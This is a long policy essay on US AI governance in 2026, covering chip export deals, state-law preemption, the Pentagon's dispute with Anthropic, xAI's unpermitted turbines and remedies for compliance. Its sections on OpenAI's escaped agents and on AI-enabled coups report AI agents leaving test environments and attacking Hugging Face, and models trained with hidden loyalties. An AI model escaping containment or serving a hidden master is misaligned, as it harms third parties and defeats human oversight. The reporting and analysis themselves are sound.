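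Trump said the 25 percent would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Jacobs reports in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that the tariff's formal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows duties on imports for national security. Courts have usually let presidents use this power broadly.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the administration designed the tariff to get around the Constitution. A court might agree with him. In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services exporters received. The chip tariff is a quarter of the chip's price, which has little to do with the cost of testing it. The government can answer that the duty falls on imports, and that a Taiwanese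 chip passing through the country is not the kind of export the Constitution protects.

A ruling may be hard to get, because a court needs a plaintiff whom the tariff has harmed, and Nvidia, which pays it, has little wish to sue. Huang called the chance to sell in China "a big gift" and said the company would accept the same terms for its newer Blackwell chips. Congress had also weakened the usual checks through the 2018 act, which exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary federal rules on public comment and from most court review.

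The same act gave Congress one useful tool, which Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House committee, used in November 2026 to publish normally confidential licence records. The records showed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips in six months and that officials had approved the nearly 880,000 described earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

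His committee then questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), which is the majority's account, states that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls, sent Nvidia a draft of the security conditions for H200 sales. According to this account, Teter showed the draft to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with American agencies. Agencies often consult industry, but here the buyers that the conditions were meant to constrain proposed edits before the American public knew what the conditions were.

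The payments also give the government a reason to approve sales, because refusing a licence on security grounds now means giving up revenue. If Nvidia paid duty on the full $2.4 billion of H200s it sold China in the three months to October, the government earned about $600 million. At $30,000 per chip, the duty on all 880,000 approved chips would have been $6.6 billion. The arrangement also makes it harder for the United States to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to forgo their own sales of chip-making machines.

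### An order against state laws

A federal law overrides conflicting state laws, but Congress has to pass it first. Congress passed such a law for nuclear power. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, though a state may still refuse new ones on economic grounds.

Congress has so far declined to do the same for AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July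 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

The White House says it wants a single national standard that imposes as few burdens as possible, and companies have practical reasons to want one too. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's head, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting requirements cost small companies the most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

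This is a good argument for Congress to pass a law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the president has no power to remove state laws on his own. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 to protect the states' authority over AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

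The order is more careful than some critics suggest, since it doesn't repeal any state law and the Justice Department is entitled to ask a court to strike one down. The condition on broadband money is more legally doubtful, because Congress created the fund and normally decides what states must do to receive it. By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled on the task force's case or the commission's theory.

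The pressure on states may still have had an effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's 2024 AI act in court. In May 2026, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the act with a law that relies mainly on notices, and EPIC says many safety and testing requirements disappeared. The order can't be the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the act and businesses had wanted changes from the start. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law the same year, over the trade group's objections.

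Congress is now working on its own law, the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The first version would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a change that would let stricter state laws stand. If the bill passes with that change, the companies may get a national minimum rather than the single set of rules they wanted.

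### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two federal laws let the Defense Department exclude a supplier that poses a risk to its systems. Governments have traditionally used such powers against hostile or compromised suppliers. The department must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but it can act first when there is an urgent national security need.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two later negotiated how the armed forces could use its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and in March 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk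 under both laws.

The government argued that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse a task the military needed. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, since voters elect the officials who direct the armed forces and nobody elected Anthropic. If a use of AI is lawful but unwise, Congress can forbid it, and it may seem strange for a contractor to forbid it first.

Anthropic replied that it had been open about its limits and that the government was punishing it for criticising official policy. It could also have pointed out that a department unhappy with a contractor's terms can buy from someone else. Beyond ending a contract, the designation required other companies to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

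The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California rejected the designation under one of the laws as "illegal and baseless" and found it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that whether the law applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

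The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any software supplier. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

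On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the required notice (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Whether the designation bypassed required procedures is therefore still an open legal question.

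Contractors should treat the surviving designation as binding for now, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. Other federal agencies can still use Claude. But any developer that builds limits into a model now knows that it could lose its defence business, including sales to the department's contractors. The Commerce Department's June export order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, followed a report of weak safeguards. The two decisions concerned different uses and don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer would struggle to tell from them what the government wants.

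### What the next Congress can do

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was part of the reason. In one exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Meeks is in line to chair the committee that questioned Nvidia.

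The new majorities can demand documents and question officials under oath, but they are too small to override a presidential veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need Republican help, or would have to put their limits into spending and defence bills that the president wants to sign.

Elections are also a slow check. Huang answered the committee's questions almost 16 months after the first revenue deal. Congress can change the terms of future licences, but it can't recall chips that have already reached China.

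### Fewer people to refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had voted to lift martial law, and the troops withdrew.

Anyone who seizes power has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader would need far fewer people if AI systems could do their work. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that loyalty could carry over into later models and the armed forces that use them.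 Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that an order needs n people, and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 87 percent with 100 people and about 10 percent with five. In practice, one refusal rarely stops an order, because a commander can find someone else. Soldiers also influence one another's courage and fear, so their refusals are not independent. Still, a leader who needs only five people can choose them for their loyalty, but cannot do that with a whole army.

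People can refuse to help with a project only if they know what it is. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who did know, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own attempt. Security officers told him not to explain his reasons to his colleagues. AI systems could divide a project into harmless-looking tasks, keeping the staff who are still needed equally uninformed.

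One good objection to the scenario is that AI in 2026 can attack computer networks but can't occupy a parliament. Another is that an army of robots would take years to build and would be hard to hide in a public budget. But surveillance and paperwork are easier to automate, so officials who might refuse to draw up lists of opponents could become unnecessary before soldiers do.

Courts, state governments, journalists and opposition parties would also have AI, and could use it to detect a plot and organise against it. That protects a country where many organisations have similar models, which is roughly the situation today. It would protect much less if one project were far ahead, and a government could create that lead by restricting the best models to itself for security reasons.

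A machine might also be a better check than a soldier who fears for his career. The Air Force ended Major Hering's career for asking a question, and a model can't be threatened that way. Whether it refuses an order depends on how its developers trained it and who can change it afterwards.

Davidson and his co-authors base several of their proposed safeguards on this point. Developers and governments would set rules against using AI to seize power, and military systems would have to follow the law, whoever gave the order. Independent auditors would check AI systems for hidden loyalties. Several institutions would share access to the most powerful systems so that no small group had sole access, and oversight bodies would be told how officials used them. These measures would have to be in place before anyone was tempted to break them. Some also conflict with other goals. Giving more institutions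 access to a model, for instance, makes it easier to steal.

The Anthropic case shows how hard it will be to settle who decides which orders a model refuses. The Defense Department asked for all lawful uses, so in principle it could accept a model that refused only unlawful orders. But under the appeals court's reasoning, a company that added such a refusal on its own authority might still count as a supply-chain risk. Congress could resolve this by passing a law that requires the refusal.

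A model required to refuse unlawful orders would still have to recognise them. Two federal courts took about half a year to decide whether the government had acted lawfully towards Anthropic, and they reached different results under different statutes. A model can't wait that long, so the rule would probably have to cover only clear cases, such as an order to keep legislators out of the legislature.

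## What happens when companies and individuals act without public authority?

Gibbons points out in War on the Rocks that American voters choose the president who can order a nuclear launch, and Congress can impeach that president, whereas an executive who releases a powerful AI model answers to investors. Gibbons adds that most Americans are uneasy even about the president's sole authority to order a launch, and that Amodei himself called in June 2026 for the government to intervene and stop companies from deploying risky models.

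A company's nearest equivalent to impeachment is its board's power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which ran a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity and not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but not enough support inside the company to keep him out.

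Company executives are in one respect easier to hold to account than presidents. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts. Company executives have no such immunity, and the Florida Attorney General's Office is asking a court to hold Altman personally liable for harm it says he caused Floridians.

Companies can also reasonably say that private firms have always made risky products, and that their engineers understand a model better than any official does. These arguments are a good defence when a law covers the risk and the company obeys it. They are weaker when the company breaks the law, when no law covers the risk, or when the public's only protection is a promise that the company withdraws.

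### Gas turbines without permits

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs its chatbot Grok in data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, and powers them partly with its own gas turbines. At the first site it ran up to 35 turbines that the civil rights organisation NAACP said had no permits. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. For its second data centre, Colossus 2, it installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP counted 27 there when it sued in April 2026. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

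The federal Clean Air Act requires the owner of a large source of pollution to get a permit before building it. The NAACP argues in its complaint that by not applying, xAI avoided having to install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

xAI's account is that it relied on what officials told it. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator said the turbines needed no permit because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had told the company this, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. But on 30 October she ruled that the regulator's view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not mobile under the federal rules. She has yet to rule on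 the NAACP's request to stop them while the case continues, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

The company also had support from elected officials. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that the company's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and that shutting down the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", Our Tupelo reports. The US Justice Department called the data centre a matter of "paramount national security" and asked the judge to end the case. She refused, because Congress had meant to let people sue even when governments decline to enforce the act. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the department asked for permission to appeal on 30 November.

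xAI had a state regulator's approval, so it would be unfair to say that it simply ignored public authority. On the judge's reading, though, the regulator had no power to waive the federal rule. The dispute reached a court only because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue.

The same regulator has been stricter about water. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* describes two notices the regulator sent in August, alleging that the company began building on about 30 acres before it had storm-water permits. The company says it is cooperating. It told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, which is 0.03 percent of its investment in Southaven.

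The air-pollution penalties could be much larger, at up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum for a year would be about $45 million for one violation, or about $1.2 billion if the judge counted 27 turbines separately. A company in a hurry might accept the smaller sum as part of the price of building quickly, but probably not the larger one. In August, xAI said it would replace the turbines with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

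A company could not start an American nuclear reactor this way, because it needs a federal licence to possess the fuel and a supplier must check that licence before delivering any. Anyone with enough money can buy a gas turbine, so the permit requirement depends on the buyer applying or on somebody noticing that it didn't.

### OpenAI's escaped agents

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no federal law set a minimum standard for the environments where developers test models that can hack. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack.

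California has tried to fill the gap with older laws. On 16 November it sued OpenAI for "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment before they attacked.

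The most serious allegation may be about disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had told the public about only 27 incidents. No court has tested those numbers, and the two counts may not use the same definition of an incident. If the numbers are accurate and comparable, OpenAI's public reports left out most of the cases.

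OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company has called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Other developers have reported escapes, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

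OpenAI was also late to notify Australia about files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Unless a law sets a deadline, a company can largely choose when to report an incident, even though the people affected can't protect themselves until they know about it.

California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation instead. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders to change the company's practices. Those orders would probably matter more than the fines.

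Other officials began inquiries after the attack and are still gathering information. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The Federal Trade Commission is examining the whole industry, and attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI for information (Reuters, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

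### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. No law required the promise, and Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

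Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. The argument is plausible, since a pause by one company would not have stopped OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth most when it is hard to keep.

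Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked, and people who had trusted the pledge had no way to enforce it. States usually have to do more to leave a treaty. The NPT, for instance, requires a notice period, which gives other governments some time to respond.

Critics should be careful, because a company that drops a promise gets more criticism than one that never made it, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A law covering every developer would also remove Anthropic's reason for backing out, at least where its competitors were subject to it.

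### What can make a company comply?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

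Voluntary schemes can work, and the nuclear industry has one of the best. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect members' plants. Ferguson cites the political scientist Andy Hall, who says effective schemes need expert independent assessors, broad membership, a penalty for staying out, and backing from an outside authority such as a regulator, insurer or court. A nuclear utility that ignored the institute would face higher insurance costs, and the federal regulator could close its plant. The AI accord has auditors and includes most of the leading American developers, but it has no comparable penalty for leaving and no regulator backing it. CAISI, the federal centre that tests models, has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a top laboratory pays one senior researcher.

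The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a developer to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion. The Commission could not use these powers before 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will apply them. An American developer could avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe, but would lose a large market.

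California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The developer can change the framework if it publishes and explains the change, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge. The law also defines incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, which may help explain why California's suit rests on broader laws.

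New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois uses a different method. Since 2008, it has required companies to get written consent before collecting people's fingerprints or face scans, and people can themselves sue a company that collects their data without consent. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle one such suit over its face-recognition software.

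| Remedy | What it can compel | Largest penalty | Use by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | None | Relies on companies keeping their word |
| EU AI Act | Documents, tests, and withdrawal of a model from the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible only since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | The state's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws |
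| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | None, since it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Written consent for face scans and fingerprints | $5,000, for an intentional or reckless violation | Many private lawsuits and large settlements |

For a company that takes in 50 billion a year, a fine of 1 million is about ten minutes of revenue, while the maximum European fine is about 11 days of revenue. The state laws will therefore probably do more by forcing companies to disclose information than by fining them. That information also helps other people sue.

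Companies resist disclosure for the same reason. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to reveal what data they train on. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Training data can be a trade secret, and some facts that would help the public judge a model would also help a competitor. The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI rules and has support from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, has raised more than $125 million, according to Ferguson.

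Hawley would make AI developers liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Liability doesn't require legislators to foresee each danger, and it gives a company a reason to spend money on safety before anything goes wrong. But it works poorly for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Congress faced the opposite problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private firms would not build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance but capped their liability, and taxpayers took on part of the risk.

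### What Klaus Fuchs passed on

Fines on companies do little to deter an individual who acts from conviction. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain sent him to the United States in late 1943, and the next year he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main parts and their dimensions. He later reported how much uranium-235 and plutonium the United States was making, from which Moscow could estimate the size of the American arsenal.

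In the 1930s MI5, the British security service, received a report from a Nazi German consulate that Fuchs was a communist, but gave it little weight. Britain needed physicists, and nobody had evidence that Fuchs was disloyal. American officials accepted the British clearance without investigating him themselves. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer let scientists discuss the whole project in seminars because he thought they would solve problems faster, so Fuchs learned far more than his own work required.

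American codebreakers identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in 1949 from wartime Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He had spied for more than seven years. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb.

AI companies also face Oppenheimer's choice. Researchers work faster when they can see one another's results and use the best models, but each person with access adds to the risk of a leak.

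### How Khan built his network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. In 1974 he spent 16 days at its plant in Almelo translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge, although his clearance did not cover such secrets. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. The company moved Khan to less sensitive work, and in December 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time, said 30 years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him.

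Khan then ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. Export controls missed much of this trade because the network spread it across several countries. For example, a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai sent them on. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a single part could pass for ordinary industrial equipment. Chip smugglers have since used Malaysian companies in a similar way.

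In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A. Q. Khan, whose network had supplied the parts, confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted without its permission, but many outsiders doubt he could have shipped such equipment for years without the army's help. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every country to control exports of such goods and to outlaw helping private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

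Intelligence agencies had watched Khan for decades before anyone stopped him. The United States had reasons not to press Pakistan too hard, because Pakistan was a useful ally against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and later against al-Qaeda. Better lists of controlled goods would not have removed those reasons.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises when several people or organisations can each take an action alone that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each one acts on its own judgment, the action happens as soon as one decides in favour, even when all the others think it is a mistake.

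If 20 independent actors each have a 5 percent chance of releasing something, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A harmful release can happen even if no actor is malicious or careless. If a release would do one unit of net harm, and each actor's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit, each actor has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent. The actor who goes ahead tends to be the one who most overestimated the release's value, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

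Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published in April. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive. Joliot had published partly because he believed others would do so anyway, but his decision affected every other physicist.

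Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position talk to one another before acting, and ask why others with the same information have held back. They could also agree to follow the group's decision. If a release needed the support of more than half of the 20 actors, and each still had an independent 5 percent chance of favouring it, the chance of release would be less than one in a billion.

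AI developers do not decide independently, which can raise or lower the risk of a harmful release. They read the same research, so they may all reach the same sound conclusion or all make the same error. A release by one also gives the others a reason to follow, because the technology is already available. The unilateralist's curse applies most strongly to open-weight models, since no other developer can reverse the decision to publish one.

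Laws can reduce either the number of actors or the chance that each acts. Cutting the number from 20 to five lowers the overall chance of a release from 64 to 23 percent. Keeping all 20 but halving each one's chance to 2.5 percent lowers the overall chance to 40 percent. Cutting the number of actors lowers the risk more in this example, but it would give the remaining five developers even more of the unelected power that worries Gibbons.

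Following the group also does harm when the group is wrong. If most members overestimate a danger, majority rule blocks a useful discovery. A rule that lets any one member veto an action creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone.

### Warnings that serve the public

The same arithmetic can help the public when the leaked information is a warning. If 20 engineers know that their company is hiding a dangerous accident, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A rule requiring everyone to follow the group would keep the accident secret.

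Fuchs, too, believed he was serving a good cause, so sincerity can't be the test. He secretly gave a dictatorship the means to build a weapon and left the British and American public no say. A whistleblower tells a regulator, a legislature or the public about a danger and lets them decide what to do.

In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other atomic scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had refused published terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it before Hiroshima. That autumn atomic scientists went to Congress and the newspapers to oppose a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy, and helped defeat it.

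People who issue a warning can also come to regret its results. Szilard had drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The letter left the decision to an elected president, but it helped start the American project. Late in life Einstein called signing it his biggest regret, according to War on the Rocks.

How much a whistleblower reveals matters too. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov told a Moscow newspaper that his country had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets but later dropped the case. The public needed to know that the programme existed. After moving to the United States, he also published the agents' chemical structures in a 2008 book, which is much harder to defend than his first disclosure.

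Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it, which could make warning the public expensive. It ended the practice after journalists reported it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to drop such agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously.

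Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. Reporting to a regulator first lets someone with the right expertise check the claim before it does unfair damage. That works only if the regulator is willing to act, and the turbines in Southaven show that it may side with the company.

California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on older, general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct.
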